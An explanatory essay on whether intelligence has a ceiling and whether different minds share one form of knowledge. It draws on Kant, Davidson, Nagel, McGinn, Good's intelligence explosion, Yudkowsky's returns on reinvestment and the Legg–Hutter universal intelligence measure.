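# Can intelligence grow without limit, and do all minds share one form of knowledge?

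## What the two questions ask

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical machine that far exceeds people at almost every kind of intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Google DeepMind, requires such a system to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Forecasts of such machines tend to assume that intelligence is a quantity that can keep rising past the human level, perhaps forever. They also tend to assume that a more intelligent mind would have more of the same kind of knowledge we have, so that its physics would be a continuation of ours.

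Both assumptions are open to dispute, and each combines claims that can be true or false separately. Capability is what a system can get done, measured by the tasks it completes. Intelligence is the general ability behind capability across many tasks, and whether it is a single quantity is part of the dispute. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but nobody calls it intelligent for that. Genewein and colleagues likewise don't count AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as superintelligent, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

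In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes intelligence from advanced capability. He treats intelligence as a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. His influential argument about the dangers of AI relies on capability and depends very little on the word "intelligence". Forecasters can often take the same approach, since jobs, weapons and discoveries all depend on which tasks machines complete. Intelligence becomes relevant again when forecasters want to use results on tested tasks to predict performance on untested ones.

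### Three claims about growth

"Intelligence scales without bound" may mean that intelligence has no ceiling, that its ceiling lies far above the human level, or only that the growth of recent years will continue. A ceiling here is a level that a quantity can approach or reach but never pass. An unbounded quantity eventually passes any given level, even if it grows slowly.

Steady improvement does not rule out a ceiling. In the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, each step closes half of the remaining gap to 1. The value is about 0.999 after ten steps and about 0.999999 after twenty, but it never reaches 1. A system whose yearly test scores followed this pattern would set a new record every year and still never score above 1.

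The logarithm, by contrast, eventually passes every level, though it grows more and more slowly. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2 and of 1,000 is 3, so each increase of 1 requires ten times the input. Reaching 100 would require an input of 1 followed by a hundred zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because the logarithm still has no upper limit, diminishing returns do not prove that there is a ceiling either. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he points out that adding 1/n at the nth step produces unbounded growth even though the additions shrink towards zero. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … first passes 10 at its 12,367th term.

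Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the gains appear to continue however much money is spent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three trends: cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). Under Altman's rule, a tenfold rise each year adds one equal step in intelligence, or ten steps in a decade. If capability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, it would multiply by ten billion over the same decade. Neither rule sets an upper limit. If spending held steady, each logarithmic step would take about a year and a half. Altman adds that equal steps in intelligence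 bring rapidly increasing economic value, which would make the number of steps a poor guide to their consequences, but the essay gives no measurements to support this.

For most worries and hopes about AI, the height of the ceiling matters more than whether there is one. Suppose intelligence follows the sequence that approaches 1. The best possible mind would score about 1.4 times as much as ours if human level is 0.7 on that scale, and a thousand times as much if it is 0.001. Carlsmith argues that there is a lot of room above us because the brain is constrained. It runs on about 20 watts, its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and it has to fit inside a skull, whereas a machine can be the size of a warehouse. This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at the human level, which would be a strange coincidence. But it doesn't show how much better a faster and larger mind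 would be at science or strategy, or whether there is a ceiling further up.

There may also be several ceilings. According to Ord, even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game whose rules favour the other side, and might fail to predict chaotic systems. Those are limits on intelligence itself. Progress could stop much earlier at other ceilings, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or the training data that anyone can collect. If progress with neural networks flattened out, we would learn something about neural networks but little about how intelligent a mind can be.

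The claim that growth will continue is different again, because it concerns a stretch of time. Ord uses the logistic curve, the S-shape of a population that fills up its habitat. In the equation

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

A is the level reached so far, K is the ceiling and k sets the pace of growth. When A is one hundredth of K, the growth rate is 99% of what it would be without a ceiling, and measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect a 1% difference. When A reaches half of K, the rate is half what it would be without a ceiling. So a long run of exponential growth is compatible with a ceiling, even a fairly close one. Growth can also stop without a ceiling, if investors lose patience or governments forbid the next training run.

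The three claims are therefore nearly independent. If there is no ceiling, there is none near the human level, but little else follows. The claims also matter for different forecasts. A prediction that machines will do a certain job by 2030 requires only that growth continue until then. Machines could outdo every human institution only if there is room above the human level. The absence of any ceiling matters mainly for the very long run and for mathematical models of an intelligence explosion (rapid growth as machines build better successors) in which some quantity goes to infinity.

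Even then, the answer depends on which quantity is measured. A system that fails at one task in a hundred completes about a hundred tasks between failures, and a system that fails at one in a thousand completes about a thousand. As reliability approaches 100%, the number of tasks between failures goes to infinity. Ord uses these two measures to show that the same progress can have a limit on one scale but not on another. An infinite number of tasks between failures would mean only that the system makes no mistakes at tasks of that kind. It might still be slow to learn, or useless at harder tasks.

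Other changes of scale affect only the apparent speed of growth. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so 400 extra points mean roughly ten times better odds of winning. A chess program that gains points at a steady rate improves linearly in points and exponentially in odds. Whether progress is "exponential" may therefore depend on the scale, but if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

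### Three claims about shared knowledge

The claim that all minds share one form of knowledge is also ambiguous. It can mean that different minds make the same predictions, that their concepts can be translated into one another, or that everything they know fits into one coherent whole.

Two people can get around a town equally well using different kinds of knowledge. One remembers turns, such as left at the bakery and right at the church. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (2014), a study of human navigation, calls this route knowledge, a series of actions tied to recognisable places. The other person has a map in mind. The study calls this survey knowledge, which includes the distances and directions between places.

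People can learn the same maze about equally well while relying on different knowledge. In *Virtual navigation strategies from childhood to senescence*, Bohbot, McKenzie and colleagues (2012) had 175 young adults look for objects in a virtual maze with eight corridors leading out from the centre. Of these, 81 said they relied on landmarks and 94 on a remembered pattern of corridors or turns. The two groups made about the same number of errors while learning. When the experimenters then hid the landscape and removed the landmarks, the landmark users made more errors, averaging 0.47 against 0.18 for the other group. Landmark users have the advantage when someone has to work out a new path, because a memorised series of turns works badly there, as Bohbot and colleagues note from earlier research.

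As long as nothing changes, then, the two townspeople agree about where each familiar street leads. Philosophers of science call two theories empirically equivalent when they apply to the same cases and always make the same predictions about them. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, asks what Newton's theory of gravity predicts near a black hole, which it arguably cannot describe at all. Similarly, if the street by the church is closed, the map-user can propose a detour, while the turn-follower may have no prediction to offer.

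Theories that make the same predictions can also differ about what the world is like. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions, while in the standard theory they do not. The two arguably make exactly the same predictions, but Weatherall reports that philosophers rarely count them as the same theory. Under a stricter test that the philosophers Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine proposed in the 1970s, two theories are the same only if the statements of each can be translated systematically into statements of the other, so that truths stay true.

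In Glymour's exact version of the test, two theories with separate vocabularies are equivalent if each can define all the other's terms using only its own, in such a way that both theories, with these definitions added, prove exactly the same statements. For example, one theory of the ordering of numbers might have only "less than" and another only "less than or equal to". The first can define "less than or equal to" as "less than, or equal", and the second can define "less than" as "less than or equal to, and not equal". With suitable axioms, the two theories then prove the same statements.

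Map and turns fail this test, and they fail it in one direction only. From the map you can read off the turns for any trip. From "left, right, right" you cannot recover the map, because countless street plans fit those turns. One-way translation is worth keeping in mind with machines. A more intelligent mind might be able to express everything we know in its own terms while we could express only part of what it knows in ours. (Minds are not theories in formal logic, of course, so for them the test is an ideal and not a procedure anyone can run.)

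Whether knowledge is coherent is a separate question from whether all minds share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007) discusses whether unity belongs to reality or to our ways of thinking, and whether general relativity and quantum theory can be unified. Physicists use both theories with great success without having a single theory that contains them. Two civilisations might have these same two theories, translate them perfectly, and still have no theory that unites them.

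Experiments show how well people can navigate without a single map. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) put 14 people into virtual mazes, some of them physically impossible. Hidden "wormholes" changed the layout out of the walker's sight, so that a corridor could cross its own path without any junction. People could usually still find the shortest route between objects they remembered, but they were badly wrong when asked to point at those objects through the walls. Only one of fifty people noticed anything odd about the space in a comparable maze built by William Warren and colleagues, according to *Metric information in cognitive maps* (2023).

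The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers once suggested that people carry many separate local maps in their heads, like the sheets of an atlas, rather than a single map. No ordinary floor plan fits the wormhole maze, but a diagram of its junctions and corridor lengths describes it without contradiction. So whether a body of knowledge forms one whole depends partly on what counts as a whole.

Each claim matters to a forecaster for a different reason. If machines and people agree in their predictions, people can check a machine's forecasts against events, even if they don't know how it made them. Their ability to follow its explanations, and to catch a mistake or a deception before the event, depends on translation. Coherence affects whether the discoveries of many specialised systems would form one science that somebody could teach, or would remain separate.

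### How one question bears on the other

You need something common to count before you can say that one mind knows more than another. The comparison is easy when one mind knows everything the other knows and more. When each knows things the other does not, someone has to weigh what only the first knows against what only the second knows. If their concepts cannot be translated, it is unclear how anyone could tell which of these cases applies.

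Ranking by capability avoids much of this problem. We can compare two chess players by who wins, even if they have wholly different ideas of the game. But somebody has to choose the tasks, and different choices may give different rankings. In reply to a related worry, Carlsmith says that a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. That is fair for large gaps, where one side is better in nearly every way that matters to the person judging, but it helps less when two minds are good at different things.

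A scale of knowledge depends on something shared, but a shared form of knowledge doesn't make intelligence unbounded. In noughts and crosses, all perfect players know that best play leads to a draw, and no intelligence, however great, can beat them, so skill has a ceiling even though knowledge is shared. If two lines of machines each went on solving more problems without limit, using concepts that neither could put into the other's terms, their capability would be unbounded but they would not share a form of knowledge. Evidence that separate minds arrive at the same concepts is therefore not evidence that intelligence can keep rising, nor is rapid progress evidence that machines think as we do.

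The two questions could still be connected empirically. Genewein and colleagues discuss what they call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI systems that learn mainly from human writing may be unable to get beyond human concepts. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it would reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, sharing our form of knowledge would itself limit a machine's intelligence. The thought experiment is weaker than it sounds, since people did not get from pre-Newtonian science to relativity by reasoning from existing texts either; they needed new observations and two more centuries of mathematics. A machine that can run experiments or learn from raw measurements might form new concepts in the same way, and even machines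 confined to our concepts might outdo us by working together in large numbers.

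## Philosophers on knowledge closed to some minds, 1781–1989

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gave the classic form of the idea that a mind's own concepts limit what it can know. Most earlier philosophers had assumed that our knowledge has to conform to the world, but Kant proposed that the world as we experience it also has to conform to the mind, because the mind supplies part of its structure.

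### Kant on what the mind supplies

Kant divided the mind's contribution to knowledge into two parts. One comes from sensibility, the capacity to receive impressions from objects. Everything we see or touch appears in space and time, and Kant held that space and time are only our way of receiving impressions. He called them forms of intuition, using "intuition" to mean direct awareness of a particular thing. His main evidence was geometry. If people had learned about space from experience, they could say only that nobody has yet found a space with more than three dimensions. But geometers seem to know such things in advance and with certainty, which makes sense if the mind brings the form of space to everything it perceives.

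The other part consists of twelve basic concepts, the categories, which include cause and substance. Kant's best-known illustration compares a house with a ship. When you look at a house, you might see the roof, then the door, then the cellar, but you could have looked in another order, and you don't conclude that the roof turned into the door. When you watch a ship drift downstream, you see it first higher up the river and then lower down, and you could not have reversed the order. Your perceptions come one after another in both cases, so Kant argued that to tell a change in the world from a change in where you are looking, you must already think of events as following one another by a rule, which is the concept of cause. Nobody could learn this concept by observing events, because observing events already requires it.

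For Kant, we therefore know things only as they appear to minds like ours, never as they are in themselves. In *The Cambridge Companion to Kant's Critique of Pure Reason*, Guyer says that Kant gives up knowledge of things in themselves in exchange for certainty about the basic principles of human experience.

Kant wrote that objects reach us by affecting our senses, "to man at least", and he denied that we can judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant*, he treats sensibility as the particular way in which humans and other animals receive impressions, but understanding and reason as common to all rational beings. On his theory, space and time may reflect only how human minds work, while the categories, such as substance and cause, hold for every mind that depends on senses. If a being received impressions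 in a form other than space, we could not imagine its experience, and it might have no words that we could translate as "left of" or "between". But if it thought by applying concepts to what it sensed, it would still have to distinguish lasting things from passing states, and causes from effects.

This does not imply a ceiling on intelligence. Kant expected discoveries in mathematics and natural science to continue without end within the limits of experience, much as someone could list fractions between 0 and 1 forever.

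Physics has since weakened his evidence. Einstein's general theory of relativity describes a curved space and time that don't follow Euclid's geometry. Nobody can picture it as we picture a room, yet physicists calculate with it and check the results against planets' orbits and the bending of starlight. Kantians can answer that physicists still read their instruments in ordinary space. Even so, a form of intuition seems to restrict what people can picture far more than what they can find out.

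### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Later thinkers modified Kant's theory by suggesting that the basic concepts that shape experience might differ between peoples or periods. Philosophers call a set of such concepts a conceptual scheme. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that the Hopi language contains a picture of the world that English cannot match, and the historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued that we cannot make sense of such claims. He pointed out that Whorf explains in English what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn describes past science in present-day language. If one language can describe both schemes, they cannot differ as deeply as these claims suggest.

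Davidson tied conceptual schemes to languages. Speakers of different languages share a scheme if somebody can translate one language into the other, so minds with wholly different schemes would speak languages with no translation between them. One could quickly rule out such languages by saying that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity as speech is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson believed this but thought it needed an argument. He pointed out that speaking requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and that we can hardly credit a creature with a belief as specific as "perseverance keeps honour bright" unless we can translate its words.

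Approaching the alien language in stages does not help either. Davidson considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, he argued, we would start to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

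Anyone who believes in alien schemes therefore needs a way to recognise a language without translating it. Davidson found two candidates in the literature. The first is that a scheme organises the world, or experience, but people can organise only what has parts. You can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but you would be baffled if asked to organise the closet itself without touching them. A language that organised experience would have to pick out events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, and so would be very like ours. The second is that a scheme fits experience. But a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is a true theory, so a scheme different from ours would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

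Davidson next draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The statement names the German sentence and then translates it. Davidson thought that this requirement captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. If so, we cannot understand truth in another language except through translation into our own, and the description "true but not translatable" has no content.

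That leaves languages that we can translate only in part. You and a friend watch a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in the position of the smaller mast.) Your friend either has misjudged the boat or uses the word differently from you, and if he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely. You can reason like this only because you assume he is right about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat and that it has masts. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks that interpreters must make it. When an alien rejects a sentence that we are sure of, we can attribute this to a different belief or to a different concept, and no evidence requires us to choose one explanation over the other.

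Davidson wrote that if we can't intelligibly say that conceptual schemes are different, we can't intelligibly say that they are one. On his view, the claim that all minds share one form of knowledge is as empty as its denial, at least when it is about schemes as wholes.

The argument is weakest in its step from what we could recognise to what could exist. Scholars treated the Linear B tablets from Crete as writing for about half a century before Michael Ventris deciphered them in 1952. The language turned out to be Greek, so this is not a counterexample, but people had good evidence of a language before they had a translation, and that evidence did not guarantee that they would find one. Tarski's requirement leaves the same gap. It specifies what a theory of truth for Plutonian, written in English, would have to contain. If nobody can write that theory, we cannot say which Plutonian sentences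 are true, but some may still be true.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel attacked this part of Davidson's position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), opposing the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that "could" here means we might need teaching, as someone who has never seen snow might need to be shown it, but would not need dramatically better mental faculties.

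In his reply, Nagel asks us to consider people who keep the mental age of nine for life and can never grasp much of what we know, and then to imagine beings who stand to us as we stand to them. Those beings might understand things that we could never conceive but that are still real. Similarly, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, we may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as a dog cannot understand calculus.

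In Edward's reconstruction, the dispute is about how widely general ideas such as "exists" and "true" apply. Nagel thinks that we can apply them to things beyond our understanding, and his opponents answer that they apply only to what is covered by our specific ideas of what sorts of things there are. The example of the nine-year-olds makes the opponents' answer hard to believe. If the nine-year-olds said that there are truths none of them can understand, they would be right, and we could list some. A philosopher among them who argued as Davidson did would wrongly conclude that every truth has a translation into their language.

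Edward suggests a reply Davidson could make. In one example, a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the other side could force checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow and never will. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as a king and a move. So a person's language can express a truth that the person can never understand. Davidson could agree that superior beings know things we can never understand, and still insist that our language can state them. Edward adds that Nagel never discusses Davidson's actual reason, the argument from Tarski.

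This defence works better for chess than for mathematics. Someone who cannot learn calculus lacks the concept of a derivative, and would still lack it with more patience or a better memory. English has a word for the concept only because adults added one. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández Iglesias similarly objects that Davidson's ban on untranslatable languages does not fit how people learn languages or how languages develop. Nobody could translate a physics textbook into the language of a two-year-old, though the child's parents can translate most of what the child says. Hernández Iglesias is not trying to defend conceptual relativism, but thinks the case against it should not rely on the ban.

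In these examples translation fails in only one direction, as it did between the person who knows the map of a town and the person who knows the turns. Davidson said in passing that he would neglect such asymmetries, and his main argument concerns languages that cannot be translated in either direction. Nagel's adults and nine-year-olds agree about much, including chairs, rain and small numbers, and the adults know nearly everything the children know and more. Nagel's reply therefore refutes the idea that nothing lies beyond our understanding, and it makes it quite believable that human knowledge has a ceiling and that other minds could be above it. But the reply gives no example of two minds whose knowledge takes different forms. Superior beings might have knowledge of another form, but the comparison with children is no reason to expect it, because ordinary children acquire our concepts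 as they grow up.

### Bats and bounded minds

Bats are a better example of minds that differ from ours without being superior. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel noted that bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. Presumably it feels like something to perceive a moth by sonar. You can imagine having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic, but that tells you at best how it would be for you to live like a bat, and Nagel wanted to know how it is for the bat. He doubted that studying its brain would help, because science usually advances by leaving particular points of view behind, and here the point of view is what we want to know about.

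Greater intelligence would not tell us what it is like to be a bat, and a creature with only sonar would have as little idea of what it is like to see red. But the example covers only knowledge of experience. A bat capable of physics could presumably measure the speed of sound and get the same result as we do.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the name "epistemic boundedness" to the idea that the mind's make-up limits which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. A mind has only certain concepts, and it can't consider a hypothesis that it can't express with them.

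*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds three kinds of limit: syntactic, abductive and implementational. Roughly, a mind might have the right concepts but be unable to combine them, never think of the right hypothesis, or lack the memory to hold it. The chess-playing child could well lack the memory. Fodor discusses one such memory limit, the psychologist George Miller's finding that people who hear a list of unrelated items can repeat only about seven. People can easily get around this limit with pencil and paper, and a group can think of hypotheses that no member would have thought of alone. Missing concepts are harder to make up for, although some philosophers hold that human minds can in principle understand anything.

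Every mind has some make-up, so if Fodor is right about ours, other kinds of mind probably have restrictions too, but different ones. That would limit what each kind of mind can know without limiting what minds in general can know.

### McGinn on cognitive closure

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, defined this idea exactly and applied it to the mind-body problem. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and we can grasp what electrons are, which monkeys presumably cannot. Electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them, and McGinn agrees with Nagel that there may likewise be things we cannot grasp.

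McGinn illustrates closure with a mind that can form concepts only by copying its perceptions, as David Hume believed ours does. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed vessel rises with the temperature, and see that this needs explaining. The explanation involves molecules, which are too small to see with the naked eye, so this mind could never form the concept of a molecule or reach the explanation that we learn in school.

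McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain how brains produce experience. When we look inward, we find experience, but not how it depends on the brain. When we look at a brain, we find shapes, colours and processes in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain a feeling. McGinn thinks we also can't infer P from what we see, the way physicists inferred molecules. Scientists introduce theoretical concepts when they need them to explain their data, and physical data about the brain can be explained physically, without P. He also argues from Nagel's example of the bat that a full theory of its consciousness would tell us how sonar feels, and since we can't know that, we can't have the theory.

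However, McGinn's argument shows at most that neither introspection nor observing the brain leads to P by itself. Researchers combine the two when they record people's brain activity and ask them what they feel, and the combined data do include experience. In answering another objection, McGinn himself allows that we can understand a connection even if we know the two things it connects through different faculties. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) raises a different objection, that people may be able to represent a true theory that they find impossible to take in.

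Even if McGinn is right about humans, other minds might be able to solve the problem of consciousness. He calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others cannot, just as people can do arithmetic and armadillos cannot. He calls it absolutely closed if no possible mind can solve it. He leaves open which of these applies to consciousness. A mind that thought about brains and feelings as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the problem easy. If no such mind is possible, the problem is absolutely closed, which would be a limit on all minds, but only for this one problem.

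Neither kind of closure corresponds to a level on a scale of intelligence. McGinn remarks that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants with the problem if they still formed concepts as we do. He suspects that the missing theory is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language. In a later paper, he compares such limits to the limited range of sensations and emotions we can have, which is set by our species' endowment rather than by the things we are trying to know. He still held this view in June 2026, when he approved a summary of it by Closer To Truth, a television series about science and philosophy, which describes the bond between mind and brain as "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel".

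### McGinn on the limits of intelligence

In his January 2025 essay *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn discussed the limits of intelligence in general. He begins with a *Star Trek* episode about the Organians, beings of pure energy who, according to Spock, are as far above us as we are above the amoeba. McGinn doubts that anything could be a billion times more intelligent than a person and considers two reasons why not.

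McGinn takes the first limit from his reading of Nagel. Some facts are subjective, meaning that only someone with a particular point of view can know them. Objective facts don't require one, so we can know what an elephant is without resembling one. But to know how sonar feels, we would need experiences like the bat's. Even the Organians might have trouble understanding what it is like to be human. McGinn counts this as a limit on intelligence because no amount of clever thinking can provide such knowledge, though he notes that having the experience would. A woman who woke up with sonar would know something new, but nobody would call her more intelligent for it. The limit is real, but it depends on how alike two minds are and doesn't imply that intelligence has a ceiling.

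McGinn is not sure that the division is clean. Perhaps only a moral being can understand morality, and perhaps only something that exists in space can understand space. If so, more of our knowledge depends on what sort of being we are than the elephant example suggests, and very different minds would share less of it.

McGinn's second reason concerns objective knowledge. He argues that no intelligence can go beyond reality, and that reality is limited, so intelligence must be limited too. He compares reality to checkers, a game at which nobody will ever be massively better than you or I, because there is only so much to learn about it. Logic is limited in the same way, he says, and Spock already knows all of it. McGinn guesses that people are about nine tenths of the way to the limit, so aliens might be somewhat more intelligent than us, but not vastly more. Unlike Kant, Davidson, Nagel and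 Fodor, he claims that intelligence has a limit for all minds.

McGinn's examples do not support him. He also doubts that the Organians would be much better than people at chess, but people themselves differ enormously in skill. A player rated 2,800, about the level of the world's best, and a club player rated 1,600 know the same rules, yet the rating formula puts the odds between them at a thousand to one. Logic and arithmetic do not support him either. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms includes ordinary arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure could list its theorems, then some truths of arithmetic are not among those theorems. Simple rules can have endless consequences, so even if all the laws of nature fitted on one page, we might never run out of truths to discover.

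McGinn's own earlier work makes the figure of nine tenths doubtful. To say what fraction of reality we have understood, we would need some idea of how much is left. A monkey cannot form the concept of an electron, so it does not count electrons among the things it has yet to understand. If we are closed to some truths in the same way, they are missing from our list of open questions, and we could answer nearly every question on the list while understanding only a small part of reality. Even if the number of truths were limited, that would limit knowledge but not necessarily intelligence, since two minds might both learn everything there is to know, one in a day and the other in ten thousand years.

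## From Good's ultraintelligent machine to measures with a ceiling, 1965–2016

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that machines would become far more intelligent than people, sixty years before McGinn guessed that people are nine tenths of the way to the limit of intelligence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines that are better at design. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything again. He forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). He declined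 to guess how the later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

### Returns on intelligence

Good's reasoning makes it plausible that each machine could improve on the last, but leaves open by how much. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) supposes that each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first machine scored 100 and the second 150, no later machine would reach 200. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies with the same example as Ord, a sum that grows without limit although its terms shrink. Both examples are mathematically sound, so the argument depends on how quickly the improvements shrink, if they shrink at all.

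The philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise that would be enough for intelligence to keep growing. His proportionality thesis, as Yampolskiy reports it, holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation of machines. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations and more than a hundredfold in 50.

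Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your own intelligence. His example is deep learning, which had made computers much better at recognising speech. That ability did nothing to improve deep learning itself, and people had to design each advance. This was a fair description of 2016. But Good's machine is by definition better than people at designing machines too, so the objection applies only to machines that fall short of Good's definition. Even the best designer can find only improvements that exist, and Yampolskiy, who thinks an intelligence explosion more likely than Walsh does, admits that their existence is still speculation.

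Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the premise as a question about investment. An AI system can use its thinking to improve its thinking, by finding better algorithms, designing faster chips or earning money for more hardware. Yudkowsky calls the extra thinking it gets back for the thinking it puts in the return on cognitive reinvestment, and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce by splitting atoms. Below 1, the reaction dies out, and above 1, it grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. A few of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without that delay the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. So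 the speed of an explosion depends on both the return and how soon the gains can be reinvested.

If the return is well below 1, self-improvement stalls. Suppose a machine with 1,000 units of thinking power gets back only the base-10 logarithm of what it invests. It gains 3 units in the first round. Investing all 1,003 units raises the total gain to about 3.0013, and another round adds less than a millionth of a unit. If the return is slightly above 1, AI might grow as the world economy does, exponentially but slowly enough for people to react. No single system would contribute more than a small part of that growth. If the return is far above 1 and the machine can reinvest quickly, it soon outdoes everyone else. Yudkowsky expects this last case.

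Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from evolution. If each improvement in our ancestors' brains had been much harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, perhaps ten times as long, but it did not. Chess programs improved through better methods as well as faster computers. Exponentially more computing power brings only a steady rise in a program's rating, which seems to count against his view, but IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. He adds that all past technology came from people whose brains stayed essentially the same, so there is no historical example of designers who could improve themselves.

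The evolutionary record is hard to quantify, as he admits, and it covers returns only up to the human level. It is some evidence that returns didn't collapse before that level, but they could still collapse beyond it as the easy improvements run out.

Returns on intelligence also need a unit of measurement, because without one nobody can check whether an investment of intelligence produced more than was put in. Yudkowsky loosely describes intelligence as the "smartish stuff" that comes out of brains and lets people play chess and invent guns. He argues that a machine powerful enough to transform the world would matter whatever anyone called it. That is sensible for predicting what machines will do, and close to Carlsmith's reliance on capability, but it provides no way to measure returns.

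### The Legg–Hutter measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent, such as a person or a program, takes turns with an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins strongly favour heads, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and switch to guessing two.

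The total reward from any environment cannot exceed 1, so an agent's expected reward in each lies between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

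To make "simple" exact, they use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

Here U is the reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand of any given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

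No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose K is above a million bits. That short program would be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Environments are programs too, so they also have a complexity. If V(π, μ) is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the agent's intelligence is

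Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue scores badly because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. K is uncomputable, so nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing an agent on a large random sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) later took a related approach.

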